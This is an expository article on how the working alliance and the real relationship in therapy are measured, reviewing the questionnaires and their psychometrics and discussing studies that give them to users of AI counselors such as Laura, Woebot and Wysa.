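# Working alliance and perceived authenticity as measures of the relationship between people and AI counselors

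## The therapeutic alliance and the real relationship

Working alliance and therapeutic alliance are two names for the collaborative relationship between a client and a therapist. In a strong alliance, the two agree on goals and methods and trust each other enough to do the work. Researchers have measured the alliance with short questionnaires since the late 1970s, and higher scores are associated with better results in every major kind of talking therapy. Some researchers now give the same questionnaires to users of AI counselors, meaning any program that holds counseling conversations, from scripted chatbots to language models.

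After a session with an AI counselor, a user may rate the relationship highly because they settled on a sensible plan for sleeping better and found the program useful in carrying it out. Or they may do so because they feel that the counselor cares about them, and they could be mistaken about that. Theorists of human therapy distinguish these two aspects of a relationship. The working alliance is the tie between people who are getting something done together. The real relationship, a term the psychologist Charles Gelso developed, is the personal side of the tie, which includes how genuine the two people are with each other and how accurately each sees the other.

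### Rogers's conditions for change

In 1957 the American psychologist Carl Rogers listed six conditions that he thought necessary and sufficient for a person to change in therapy. The client and therapist must be in psychological contact. The client must be incongruent, meaning that their picture of themselves does not match what they experience, which leaves them anxious or vulnerable. The therapist must be congruent, at least within the relationship. The therapist must also accept the client without conditions, which Rogers called unconditional positive regard, and understand the client's world empathically. Finally, the client must perceive that acceptance and empathy, at least minimally.

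Rogers wanted the therapist to be congruent, meaning "freely and deeply himself" and accurately aware of his own experience. A congruent therapist who is bored knows that he is bored, but he need not say so. Congruence excludes indiscriminate self-disclosure as well as deception, according to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Congruence/genuineness*, a British digest of the research.

Rogers's last condition was that the client perceive the therapist's regard and empathy. He did not require the client to perceive the therapist's congruence as well. Later theorists argued that the client's perception of congruence affects the result more than the congruence itself. On that view, a therapist's inner state might not matter at all if the client never noticed that congruence was missing, though this implication had little importance while every counselor was a person.

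### Bordin's goals, tasks and bond

Unlike Rogers, who described what a therapist brings, Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, described what therapist and patient do together. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) complained that therapies were multiplying faster than anyone could test them, and he wanted a concept that would fit all of them. He found it in psychoanalysis, where writers such as Elizabeth Zetzel and Ralph Greenson had discussed the patient's cooperation with the analyst, and restated it as agreement on goals, assignment of tasks and development of a bond.

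Bordin's example for goals is psychoanalytic treatment, which rests on a shared view that the patient's unhappiness comes in good part from the patient's own ways of thinking, feeling and acting. A person who is short of food or lives under threat of violence cannot sensibly accept that view. Bordin thought one group of therapists had succeeded with poor clients because they first helped with the "mundane" problems of staying alive. Behavior therapists tend to negotiate narrower goals, such as a change in how the client acts in one kind of situation.

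To illustrate tasks, Bordin describes a therapist who asks a client to count assertive acts and note the circumstances of each. He was convinced that such an assignment helps only to the extent that the client sees how it relates to the problem that brought them to therapy. Horvath and Marx add that both parties must accept responsibility for doing their part. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes an excerpt from a real session in which this agreement falters. A man in his fifth session of cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety dismisses his thought diary as "damned silly stuff". The therapist neither insists on the diary nor drops it, and asks whether the thoughts or the diary seemed silly. The man turns out to be worried about the consequences of the therapy. He fears an honest look at the wilder person he was before he married, and he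 is unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife.

Bordin compares a therapist who gives the patient a form for daily record-keeping with one who tells the patient how the patient affects other people, using the therapist's own feelings as evidence. He wrote that these bonds differ in kind, though not necessarily in strength. Two people who plan to meet three times a week for several years will also care more about liking each other than two who expect to finish within three months.

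Bordin predicted that the strength of the alliance would matter more to the result than the type of therapy. He had little direct evidence, and the best of it came from a long-term study of forty-two patients at the Menninger Clinic, where psychoanalysis and a looser psychoanalytic therapy had produced much the same results. He also thought the idea applied well beyond therapy, to student and teacher or to a community group and its leader. In a footnote he extended it to prisons, where staff and inmates typically reach an understanding to get through their time together with as little upset as possible, even though nobody is trying to change.

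### Gelso's real relationship

Bordin built Greenson's idea of a real relationship between analyst and patient into his own concept of the working alliance. Gelso treated the real relationship as a separate subject and divided it into genuineness and realism. Genuineness is being oneself with the other person, without putting on a front. Realism is perceiving the other person in ways that fit them, instead of through one's own fears and wishes. A client who hears a mild therapist as the strict father of their childhood has low realism, and so does a client who adores the therapist as a sage. Realism in this sense does not refer to how lifelike a counselor seems. A user who mistook a program for a human being would have low realism.

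The parts depend on each other, since it is hard to see a person accurately while that person is hiding. Gelso also distinguishes how much real relationship there is from whether the feelings in it are positive or negative, so two people can see each other accurately without much liking each other. Both people contribute to the real relationship, so a client who holds back significant parts of themselves makes it less genuine, however open the therapist is.

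Two people can work well together without feeling that they know each other as persons. A client who is afraid of flying might see a therapist for eight sessions, work through an agreed list of feared situations from least to most frightening, and part on good terms, yet be unable to say anything about the therapist's character. In this case the alliance is strong, but the real relationship is weak. The opposite also happens. After some years, a client and a therapist may know each other very well but no longer be able to say what they are working on.

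In practice, the alliance and the real relationship overlap in the bond. Flückiger and colleagues quote "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" as a typical alliance item, and a client who agrees with it is describing the therapist's genuineness as well as their collaboration. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016) pooled 53 studies and found that stronger alliances were associated with perceptions of the therapist as empathic and genuine. Only thirteen of those studies measured both alliance and genuineness, which is limited evidence for such a central question.

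### How strongly each goes with results

Researchers usually summarize such studies with a meta-analysis, which pools their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled figure here is a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that clients' relationship scores have no linear association with how well their therapy went.

| Quality | Who pooled the studies | Studies | Clients | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained |
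|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 295 | over 30,000 | .28 | about 8% |
| Congruence or genuineness | Kolden and colleagues | 21 | 1,192 | .23 | about 5% |
| Real relationship | Gelso, Kivlighan and Markin | 17 | 1,502 | about .37 | about 14% |

The congruence figures come from Kolden, Wang and colleagues (2019), who first published their analysis in a journal in 2018. Gelso, Kivlighan and Markin (2018) reported an effect size of d = 0.80, which converts to a correlation of about .37.

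"Variance explained" is the square of the correlation. About 8 percent of the variation in how much clients improve is associated with differences in alliance. The remaining 92 percent reflects everything else, including how ill the client was, what happened at home, the method of therapy and measurement error. If both scores follow bell curves, about 59 of every 100 clients with an above-average alliance will also improve more than average, compared with 41 of every 100 with a below-average one. This difference is real across a clinic, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much one client will improve.

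The last column isn't a reliable way to rank the three qualities, because the real relationship has the largest figure but the fewest studies. The percentages also can't meaningfully be added together, because the questionnaires overlap. Results vary a good deal around the averages. For alliance, Flückiger and colleagues found weaker links in substance use disorders (.14) and eating disorders (.15) than in depression (.26). For congruence, the link was stronger with more experienced therapists and close to zero (.06) across four studies in outpatient mental health settings.

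Flückiger and colleagues also pooled 23 samples of clients who had therapy over the internet, by email, by video or by phone, and found a correlation of .275 between alliance and outcome, nearly the same as for in-person therapy. Those studies were published before mid-2017, so none of them had a modern language model as the counselor.

### Why the correlations do not show cause

Improvement may produce the alliance, since a client who starts sleeping again after two weeks has good reason to think well of the therapist. A third factor may also produce both. For example, trusting people with supportive families may get on better with therapists and also recover faster. The timing of the ratings partly fits these explanations. The correlation between alliance and outcome is .22 when researchers measure the alliance in the first five sessions and .30 when they measure it near the end, by which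 time the client knows how therapy turned out.

Researchers would normally use random assignment to test whether a good alliance improves outcomes, but assigning troubled people to a bad relationship would be unethical, and it is not clear how to create a good one on demand, so they have relied on indirect tests. Across 66 studies, Flückiger and colleagues found that adjusting for differences such as clients' severity at intake and early gains lowered the correlation between alliance and outcome only from .25 to .22, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Studies that follow clients session by session find that changes in a client's alliance tend to come before changes in that client's symptoms. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) found that the therapist's contribution to the alliance predicted outcome and the client's did not, though Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining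 Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, describe later findings on this as somewhat mixed.

Flückiger and colleagues conclude that the alliance is a moderate "causal facilitative factor", though they acknowledge that studies of this type cannot establish cause as an experiment would. The evidence makes it less likely that the alliance is merely a by-product of getting better. But statistical adjustment removes only the influences that researchers measured, and Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, still treated the question as under debate.

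The case for genuineness is weaker, and no one has run a randomized trial. Drug and Alcohol Findings points out that therapists may find it easier to relax and be themselves with clients who are doing well, and that researchers who study client-centered therapy may already value genuineness.

### Reliability, validity and who does the rating

A reliable measure gives consistent results. When a questionnaire is meant to measure one thing, people who score high on one item should score high on the others. Two trained observers who watch the same session should also rate it similarly. The four most established alliance questionnaires do well on consistency between items, scoring between .81 and .87, where 1 is perfect.

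A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is named after, and a reliable questionnaire may not be valid. Suppose some users answer "always" to every item because they enjoy long, well-written replies. Their answers would be consistent, but the total would measure a taste for long replies. Researchers make the case for validity by checking whether scores are related to the things they should be related to and unrelated to the things they shouldn't. Even in human therapy, the case has gaps. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 different alliance measures in their studies, and the well-established ones share less than half of their variance with one another. According to one analysis of three of them, they have in common a sense of a "confident collaborative relationship".

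The client, the therapist or an outside observer can rate the alliance, and they often rate the same session differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied fifty-minute text-based counseling sessions between real clients and professional counselors on a Chinese online platform. After each session, client and counselor filled in nearly identical versions of a short alliance questionnaire. Across more than 700 sessions, their scores correlated at only .30 for goals, .30 for tasks and .22 for the bond, so the counselors had a poor idea of how close their clients felt to them.

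Clients and therapists can disagree about the alliance without either being wrong. Flückiger and colleagues suggest that they may judge it against different reference groups. Ratings from clients, therapists and observers also predict outcome about equally well, with correlations of .25 for clients and .22 for both therapists and observers. With an AI counselor, only users and observers can rate the alliance, unless a language model completes the therapist's form.

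Observers can detect real differences in genuineness. In one study in the United States, parole officers took a two-day workshop in motivational interviewing, a gentle counseling style that leaves decisions to the client. Raters who listened to tapes judged the officers less genuine after the workshop than before it. When told this, the officers explained that the new approach felt unnatural.

Observers have no stake in the conversation and may see very little of it. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare physicians' answers to 195 medical questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's answers. The raters found 45.1 percent of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. The physicians' answers had a median length of 52 words and the chatbot's 211, and as Quartz noted in July 2026, the chatbot never had to follow up. Each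 rating covered a single reply to a stranger, with no goal for the two sides to agree on and no second session.

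## How the relationship is scored: the main questionnaires

To correlate the relationship with outcomes, researchers turn a client's impression of a therapist into a number. The client rates how well each statement on a questionnaire fits, and a researcher adds up the ratings. The most common questionnaire for the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) or one of its short versions. For a quick check at the end of every session, therapists may prefer the four-question Session Rating Scale (SRS). Researchers who study genuineness use the Real Relationship Inventory, or part of an older questionnaire by Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who set out in the 1950s to test Rogers's theory.

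The table describes the forms that clients complete.

| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | Subscales | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAI | 36 | 1 (never) to 7 (always) | Goal, task and bond, 12 items each | 36 to 252 |
| WAI-SR (short revised form) | 12 | 1 (seldom) to 5 (always) | Goal, task and bond, 4 items each | 12 to 60, or a mean of 1 to 5 |
| SRS | 4 | A mark on a 10 cm line | One line each for relationship, goals and topics, approach, and overall | 0 to 40 |
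| Real Relationship Inventory | 24 | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Genuineness and realism, 12 items each | 24 to 120 |
| Barrett-Lennard's congruence scale | 16 of 64 | −3 to +3, with no zero | One of four scales | −48 to +48 |

### The Working Alliance Inventory

In his thesis at the University of British Columbia, *An exploratory study of the working alliance*, Adam Horvath set out to measure the goal, task and bond that Bordin had described. He and Leslie Greenberg published the Working Alliance Inventory in 1989. It has 36 statements, including one about being clear on one's responsibilities in therapy and one about worrying how the sessions will turn out (Alawes and Olver, 2025, *Structural and Convergent Properties of Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) Ratings*). Worry counts against the alliance, so researchers reverse the score for that statement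 before they add up the total. Therapists and observers have their own versions.

Horvath and Greenberg based the statements on Bordin's theory. They asked experts, including alliance researchers, whether each statement reflected the intended part of the theory, and tried out the questionnaire on 29 graduate students. They did not ask therapy clients whether the statements made sense or left out anything important. Paap, Karel and colleagues (2022), in *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties*, judged 66 studies of the inventory and its descendants against COSMIN, a modern set of standards for questionnaires that patients fill in. By those standards the original work was inadequate, although it met the expectations of its day. Later versions kept the theory-based statements and so have the same gap. Researchers consulted patients in only nine of the 25 later studies that examined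 the content, and only one of the 25 covered relevance, clarity and completeness together.

Nobody knows how well the questionnaire's statements cover what clients value in working with a therapist. Paap and colleagues cite interview studies in which patients filling in alliance questionnaires were reporting their satisfaction or their experience of treatment in general. Watson-Gaze (2017) interviewed clients just after they completed a version of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), because researchers knew relatively little about how clients understand the scale.

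The full Working Alliance Inventory has 36 statements, which is a lot to read after every session. Tracey and Kokotovic cut the list to twelve, and in 2006 Hatcher and Gillaspy published a different selection of twelve, the Working Alliance Inventory–Short Revised (WAI-SR). Their version separated goal, task and bond more cleanly, partly because it left out the negatively worded statements. Clients rate how often they feel that the therapist likes or appreciates them (bond), that they and the therapist set goals together (goal), and that they are working on the problem in the right way (task).

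Some research teams add the questionnaire's twelve answers and others average them, which makes no difference to how clients rank. Differences in the answer scale are a bigger problem. Some teams use a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely), which rates degree, while the usual scale rates frequency. Paap and colleagues counted 44 versions of the WAI since the original, with four kinds of answer scale. *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome Among In‐Patients* points out that scores on the five-point scale can't be compared directly with scores on the original seven-point one. For example, an average of 4 is one point below the top of the five-point scale but in the middle of the seven-point scale.

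Researchers usually report the consistency between items as Cronbach's alpha, which for most purposes is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Suppose that r is .55. With four items, alpha is .83. With twelve it is .94, and with twenty-four it is .97, although the items go together no better than before. A long questionnaire can therefore have a very high alpha without being especially coherent.

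For the twelve items together, alpha is usually above .90. It was .94 and .93 in the two groups of clients in *A large-scale evaluation of therapeutic alliance and symptom trajectories of depression*. Alpha is lower for the four-item subscales. Among the adults with ADHD in *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic*, it was .80 for task, .76 for bond and .66 for goal, a value the researchers called questionable.

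Another check is to give the same people the questionnaire twice. *Internet videoconferencing delivered cognitive behavior therapy for generalized anxiety disorder* cites a retest reliability of .93 for the WAI-SR. Paap and colleagues judged most such evidence for the WAI family to be poor, because the samples were small or because researchers waited a month or two between the two ratings. Clients may have had several more sessions by then, and the alliance itself may have changed.

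### The Session Rating Scale

Barry Duncan, Scott Miller and colleagues published the first tests of the Session Rating Scale in 2003. The client makes a mark on each of four ten-centimeter lines, which run from a poor session to a good one. The lines cover how far the client felt understood and respected, whether the session dealt with what they wanted to talk about, how well the therapist's approach suited them, and the session as a whole. The therapist measures each mark to the nearest centimeter and adds the four numbers, for a maximum of 40.

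CORC's *Session Rating Scale*, a guide for services that work with young people, lists a total below 36 out of 40, or a score below 9 out of 10 on any line, as a possible cause for concern. The therapist should then invite the client to comment. The cut-off is high because clients tend to give high scores on every alliance measure, and the developers reasoned that any hint of a problem was worth a question. A client who marks every line at 8 may seem happy but would still fall below it. A low score is weak evidence that the alliance is failing, but it gives the therapist a reason to ask what went wrong while the client is still in the room.

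*The Psychometric Properties of the Session Rating Scale* (2020) reviewed twelve studies with clinical samples and found that scores on the scale's four lines were closely related. Four of the studies reported retest correlations, which ranged from .54 to .70. These are low for a questionnaire, but the form rates a single session, so a client's answers should change when a frustrating session follows a good one. Correlations with the WAI were between .57 and .65, meaning the two share roughly a third to two-fifths of their variance. That is reasonable for a form that takes under a minute, but too little to treat the two as interchangeable. Each topic also has only one line, so no other answer on that topic can offset a careless mark.

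The scale has versions for children aged six to twelve and for groups. Researchers have also adapted it to rate programs. In *Impact of an Online Discussion Forum on Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, users of an online course rated their alliance with the course on four statements scored from 0 to 6. The highest possible total was 24, so the cut-off of 36 did not apply.

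### The Real Relationship Inventory

Gelso and colleagues published a therapist form of the Real Relationship Inventory in 2005, and Kelley and colleagues published a client form in 2010. Kelley's team started with 180 candidate statements and kept 24, half measuring genuineness and half measuring realism. They gave priority to the statements that best fitted Gelso's theory.

Some genuineness items ask about the client, such as whether they could be themselves with the therapist, and others ask about the therapist, such as whether the therapist was holding back their genuine self. The realism items include whether the therapist saw the client accurately and whether the client had a realistic understanding of the therapist as a person. Eight of the 24 statements describe a poor relationship, and researchers reverse their scoring, so strong disagreement scores 5 points. The items cover the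 client, the therapist and the pair because Gelso sees both people as contributing to the real relationship.

The client form also has twelve-item and eight-item versions. *Assessing the patient's affective perception of their psychotherapist* reported an alpha of .91 for the eight-item version. On the therapist form, therapists rate themselves, the client and the relationship. *Therapist's Assessment of Their Patient's Session‐Level Emotional Processes* reported a lower alpha, .84, for this form.

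To create a measure for observers, researchers asked eight experts on the real relationship to describe a strong one by rating the 100 statements in the Psychotherapy Process Q-sort, an existing set of descriptions of what can happen in a session. An observer then rates a recorded session on the same statements, and the session scores highly if those ratings resemble the experts' ratings.

Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of the client form, comparing the full version with the twelve-item one. Their sample was 700 adults in individual therapy in the United States, recruited through two online registers of research volunteers. The average total was 92.5 out of 120, and alpha was .97 for the full form and .94 for the short form. The two versions correlated at .98, so a researcher loses little by using the shorter one.

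As expected, scores correlated with the WAI-SR (.68) and with clients' ratings of session quality (.62). Correlations with personality traits and current symptoms were much weaker, about .15 on average, so a high score mostly reflects the therapy rather than the client's temperament or symptoms. Scores were also nearly unrelated to whether the client met the therapist in person or remotely.

The sample was biased toward clients who liked their therapists, because almost half had been in therapy for more than two years and people who dislike their therapist do not usually stay that long.

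Stefana and colleagues also calculated how much one client's score must change to exceed measurement error. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a single score, was 3.38 points on the full form (19.5 × √(1 − .97), where 19.5 is the spread of scores and .97 is their reliability). Because both scores being compared contain such errors, a client's total must change by at least 9.36 points for the change to be reliable. On the twelve-item form the threshold is 6.72 points, which is a larger share of that form's shorter scale.

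### Barrett-Lennard's congruence scale

Barrett-Lennard was looking for a doctoral topic in 1956 when Rogers circulated his paper on the conditions for change. He recalls in *The Relationship Inventory* that he decided to test the theory and needed a way to measure what the therapist offers the client. He revised the resulting questionnaire in 1964, and the main 64-item forms have changed little since. Researchers have adapted it for teachers and students, couples, and nurses and patients.

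The 64 items make up four scales of sixteen: level of regard, unconditionality of regard, empathic understanding and congruence. Clients answer each item from −3, a strong no, to +3, a strong yes. There is no zero, so they can't give a neutral answer. One congruence item is about whether the therapist seems real and genuine with the client. Another is about whether the therapist's words give a wrong impression of what the therapist is thinking or feeling, and a yes to that item lowers the score.

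The client form measures perceived congruence, because a client can judge congruence only from the outside. A therapist who hides their boredom well may get a high score, and one who is sincere but awkward may get a low one. This suits the later theorists who thought that the client's perception mattered most, but finding out whether the therapist was actually congruent also requires another source, such as the therapist's own ratings.

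The scale is also narrower than genuineness in the Real Relationship Inventory. It rates only the counselor, so a client's evasions do not lower the score.

### Scores near the top

Clients rarely say they have a bad therapist. By a common convention, a questionnaire has a ceiling effect when more than 15 percent of people get the highest possible score. Four of the studies that Paap and colleagues reviewed reported ceiling effects for a version of the WAI, and two of these studies found them in every item. The reviewers suspected that many of the other studies had the same problem, because those studies reported high average scores with a wide spread.

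When most clients score near the top of a questionnaire, it can identify poor relationships but cannot separate good ones from excellent ones. Scores also have little room to rise as therapy goes on. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, asked parents on a training course led by human therapists to rate Pat, an AI agent that gave them advice between sessions. The average WAI-SR score was 4.10 out of 5 in weeks 4 and 8, and 4.04 in week 12. In week 4 the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average, was 0.63, so the top of the scale was only about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If the parents' opinions followed a bell curve, about eight in every hundred would have been above the maximum score of 5. The flat scores may mean that the parents' view of Pat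 was stable, but a modest improvement would have been hard to see.

Some items distinguish between strong relationships better than others. Stefana and colleagues estimated how strong a client's real relationship must be for the client to have an even chance of choosing the most favorable answer to each statement in the Real Relationship Inventory. For the statement about being able to be oneself with the therapist, an average relationship was enough. For the statement that client and therapist do not really know each other realistically, where the most favorable answer is to disagree strongly, the relationship had to be about 1.5 standard deviations stronger than average. Harder items like this one kept the full inventory precise up to about two standard deviations above average, which is better than its high scores would suggest. The WAI-SR has fewer items, all worded positively.

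### Subscales that overlap

Bordin divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond, and questionnaires report a score for each, but clients don't separate the three so clearly. Alawes and Olver, who studied men in Canadian prison treatment programs for sexual offending, cite an earlier sample of 317 treated men who completed the full WAI. In that sample, task and goal scores correlated at .86, bond and goal at .74, and task and bond at .70.

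A correlation of .86 means that the two scores share about 74 percent of their variance. The true overlap is probably greater, because random error in each score lowers the correlation between them. If both subscales had a reliability of .90, their scores would correlate at only about .90 even if they measured exactly the same thing, and .86 is close to that limit. Among those men, the task and goal scores measured nearly the same opinion.

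This makes sense in practice. The man who called his thought diary silly was complaining about a task, but his underlying worry was about goals. A client who doubts the goals of therapy will often object to a task first, because the therapist has just asked them to do it.

Researchers have used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people answer alike, to study how many parts the alliance has. Paap and colleagues found 22 studies that supported three parts and 16 that supported two, usually with goal and task merged. Another seven supported a two-level structure, and two found only a single factor. Among the studies with good methods, eleven supported two parts and ten supported three. Only four of the 51 studies on the question reported a model that fitted the answers well enough to meet COSMIN's standard, and the one of these that supported three parts had a small sample.

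The two subscales of the Real Relationship Inventory overlap even more. Genuineness and realism correlated at .93 among 700 clients in a study by Stefana and colleagues. A model with two factors fitted the answers no better than a model with one, and neither fitted well. The best model had one broad factor for the real relationship and two minor ones for genuineness and realism. The broad factor accounted for about 92 percent of the variance that the items had in common. Clients' ratings therefore barely separate genuineness from realism, although Gelso's distinction may still be sound as theory, since a person can be open with someone they badly misread. A study that reports different effects for the two subscales needs strong evidence that the difference is not due to chance.

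The overlap between questionnaires is smaller. The Real Relationship Inventory and the WAI-SR correlate at .68, so they share less than half of their variance, though some of the unshared variance is random error. The bond subscale had the highest correlation with the real relationship, at .66, but goal and task were close behind, at .61 and .60. The goal and task correlations would be much lower if the real relationship and the alliance overlapped only in the bond.

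Even when two subscales correlate highly across hundreds of clients, a particular client can score well below average on one and above average on the other.

### A worked example

In this invented case, Maya has spent four weeks talking to an AI counselor about a job that makes her miserable. Its replies are kind and draw on what she told it earlier, and she can reach it at two in the morning. She wants to decide whether to resign, but the conversation keeps coming back to breathing exercises.

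After one session, Maya marks the four lines of the SRS at 9.2 for relationship, 6.0 for goals and topics, 7.1 for approach and 8.0 overall. The total is 30.3 out of 40, or 30 if she rounds each mark to the nearest centimeter as the instructions require. That is well below the cut-off of 36, and every line except relationship is below 9. A human therapist who saw these marks should ask her about them. The obvious place to begin is the low mark for goals and topics, which suggests that she thinks the sessions are about the wrong thing.

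She also completes the WAI-SR. The last column of the table shows the average scores that the 700 clients studied by Stefana and colleagues gave their human therapists. The clients answered on a scale from 0 to 5, and their scores are roughly converted here to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Subscale | Maya's points out of 20 | Maya's mean | Average client, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 17 | 4.25 | 3.9 |
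| Task | 14 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Goal | 11 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| All twelve items | 42 out of 60 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The WAI-SR has no standard cut-off like that of the SRS, so its scoring rules don't flag Maya's answers as a problem. Her overall mean of 3.5 is a little below the average client's, and a researcher who saw only that number would probably conclude that she has an ordinary alliance with the program. But her goal score is about one standard deviation below average, and her above-average bond score nearly makes up for it in the overall mean. A user who felt lukewarm about everything and alternated between 3 and 4 would have the same mean, and so would someone who agreed with the program about goals but found it cold.

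Each WAI-SR subscale has only four items, so a one-point change in one answer moves the subscale mean by 0.25. Maya's bond and goal totals differ by six points, more than one careless answer could explain. Her low SRS rating for goals supports the same reading, although she completed both questionnaires on the same evening.

The Real Relationship Inventory would be harder for her to answer. She can easily say whether she was open and honest or held back significant parts of herself, because those items are about her. With some thought, she can also judge whether the counselor's picture of her was accurate by comparing its summaries with what she meant. But she would hesitate over whether her therapist liked the real her and whether the two of them had expressed a deep and genuine caring for one another.

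Other items allow opposite answers from the same belief. Maya knows that the counselor is a language model. When asked whether she had a realistic understanding of her therapist as a person, she might strongly agree (5) because she knows what it is, or strongly disagree (1) because there is no person to understand.

Two of the reversed items have a similar problem. One is about whether the therapist's own issues colored their view of the client, and the other is about whether the therapist was holding back their genuine self. If Maya reasons that a program has no issues and no self to hold back, she will strongly disagree with both, and each will score 5 points, the same as for a candid and clear-sighted human therapist. If she thinks the questions don't apply and chooses the middle answer, each will score 3. Across these three items, her total could differ by 8 points depending on how she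 read the wording, even if her opinion of the counselor were the same. That is more than twice the inventory's standard error of 3.38.

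## The case for using therapy questionnaires with AI counselors

Maya hesitated over the Real Relationship Inventory, but she could fill in the WAI-SR without much trouble. Eight of its twelve statements concern the work of therapy, and clients of a human or an AI counselor can tell whether the exercises help and whether the sessions deal with the right problem. The case for giving therapy questionnaires to users of AI counselors starts with these statements. On this view, the alliance is what clients report about goals, tasks and bond, so a user who reports an alliance has one.

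When client and therapist disagree about their alliance in human therapy, researchers don't discard the client's score, which correlates with outcome even without the therapist's confirmation. If one person's report is enough when the counselor is human, critics need to explain why the same answers should count for less when the counselor is a program.

Bordin's theory does not obviously rule out using these questionnaires with AI counselors. He meant the working alliance to apply well beyond therapy, and a user can see the point of a thought diary even if a program suggested it. The bond is harder to apply to a program, because all four bond statements in the WAI-SR describe the counselor as liking, respecting, appreciating or caring about the client. But Bordin expected bonds to differ with the work, and some tasks may need only confidence that the program will respond sensibly.

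The Working Alliance Inventory also has a practical advantage, because there are already decades of scores from human therapy, and a questionnaire written for software would start with none. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, only had to replace "therapist" with "Woebot", the name of their chatbot. The twelve items still had good internal consistency, with an alpha of .89.

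All this assumes that the statements keep their meaning when the subject is software, which high scores cannot settle by themselves.

### Laura, the exercise adviser

Researchers gave the inventory to users of a software agent long before language models could hold a conversation. In late 2002, a team at MIT ran a six-week trial for adults, mostly students, who wanted to exercise more. *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005) describes the agent, Laura, an animated adviser who spoke aloud, gestured and changed her expression. Users mostly replied by picking from a menu, because speech recognition was not good enough for small talk.

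Everyone got the same exercise program. In one group, 33 people talked with a sociable version of Laura that asked where they were from, expressed sympathy when they felt ill, made jokes and asked whether it was talking too much. Another 27 talked with a businesslike version that discussed only exercise, and 31 used web forms without Laura.

Both Laura groups completed the full 36-item inventory on days 7 and 27. On the seven-point scale, the average bond score on day 7 was 4.51 for the sociable Laura and 4.30 for the businesslike one. On day 27 the scores were 4.64 and 4.33. Bickmore and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. The day 7 difference would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test. Sociable behavior increased the bond, but goal scores, task scores and totals did not differ reliably, so the paper's summary that it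 increases "working alliance" is too broad. People with the sociable Laura were also keener to continue working with her, but they exercised no more than the others.

This design is good evidence for the questionnaire because it doesn't depend on a comparison with human therapists. The two groups got the same advice from the same animated figure, so if the questionnaire measured only satisfaction with the exercise program, they should have scored alike. Instead, their scores differed on the subscale where Bordin's theory predicts a difference. Users also distinguished fairly well between individual statements. By day 27, users of the sociable Laura were more inclined to believe that she was genuinely concerned about their welfare, but no more or less inclined to think she was hiding her feelings toward them.

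However, the effect may not be dependable. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* describes an experiment in which 121 people followed an exercise program with a text-based agent. The researchers varied how human its messages looked and how personal they sounded, and neither change affected WAI-SR scores. Laura had a face and a voice, which may be why her manner mattered more.

### Woebot and Wysa

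Woebot was a smartphone app that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) in conversations of five to ten minutes a day. It presented itself as a robot, with robot friends and habits, and its scripts included reminders that it was not a real person. Darcy and colleagues worked for the company that made Woebot.

Researchers invited 177,212 adults who had registered for Woebot in 2019 and 2020, and 36,070 of them, about one in five, completed the WAI-SR within five days of first using the app. The average score was 3.36 out of 5, with 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for goal and 2.99 for task. The statement that Woebot and the user respect each other averaged 4.20. The statement that the user is clearer about how they might be able to change had the lowest average, 2.53.

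Wysa was a similar CBT app. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, invited 67,215 new users in December 2021 and included the 1,205 who consented and screened positive for anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, participants rated their alliance with it 3.64 on average, with 3.98 for bond. Three days later, 226 answered again, and the average was 3.75. The paper describes this as an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the people who came back may have been the ones who liked Wysa most. The research team included company staff.

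Beatty and colleagues also searched users' messages for words that suggested a bond. They found thanks from 212 people and complaints of being misunderstood from 15. One user told Wysa that it had no emotions but also said, "you go out of your way to help others". That person felt some gratitude while understanding what Wysa was, and the case for the questionnaires depends on people being able to do both. But the search covered only conversations that contained the chosen words, so it can't show how common such feelings were.

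Both studies tested technology that is now outdated. Wysa's software interpreted what users typed, but staff had written its replies in advance, and Woebot also worked from scripts. In newer counselors, a large language model writes each reply. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, contrasts their open-ended conversation with the programmed decision trees of earlier chatbots. Woebot's low task score in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how a current program would score.

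### Clare and Therabot

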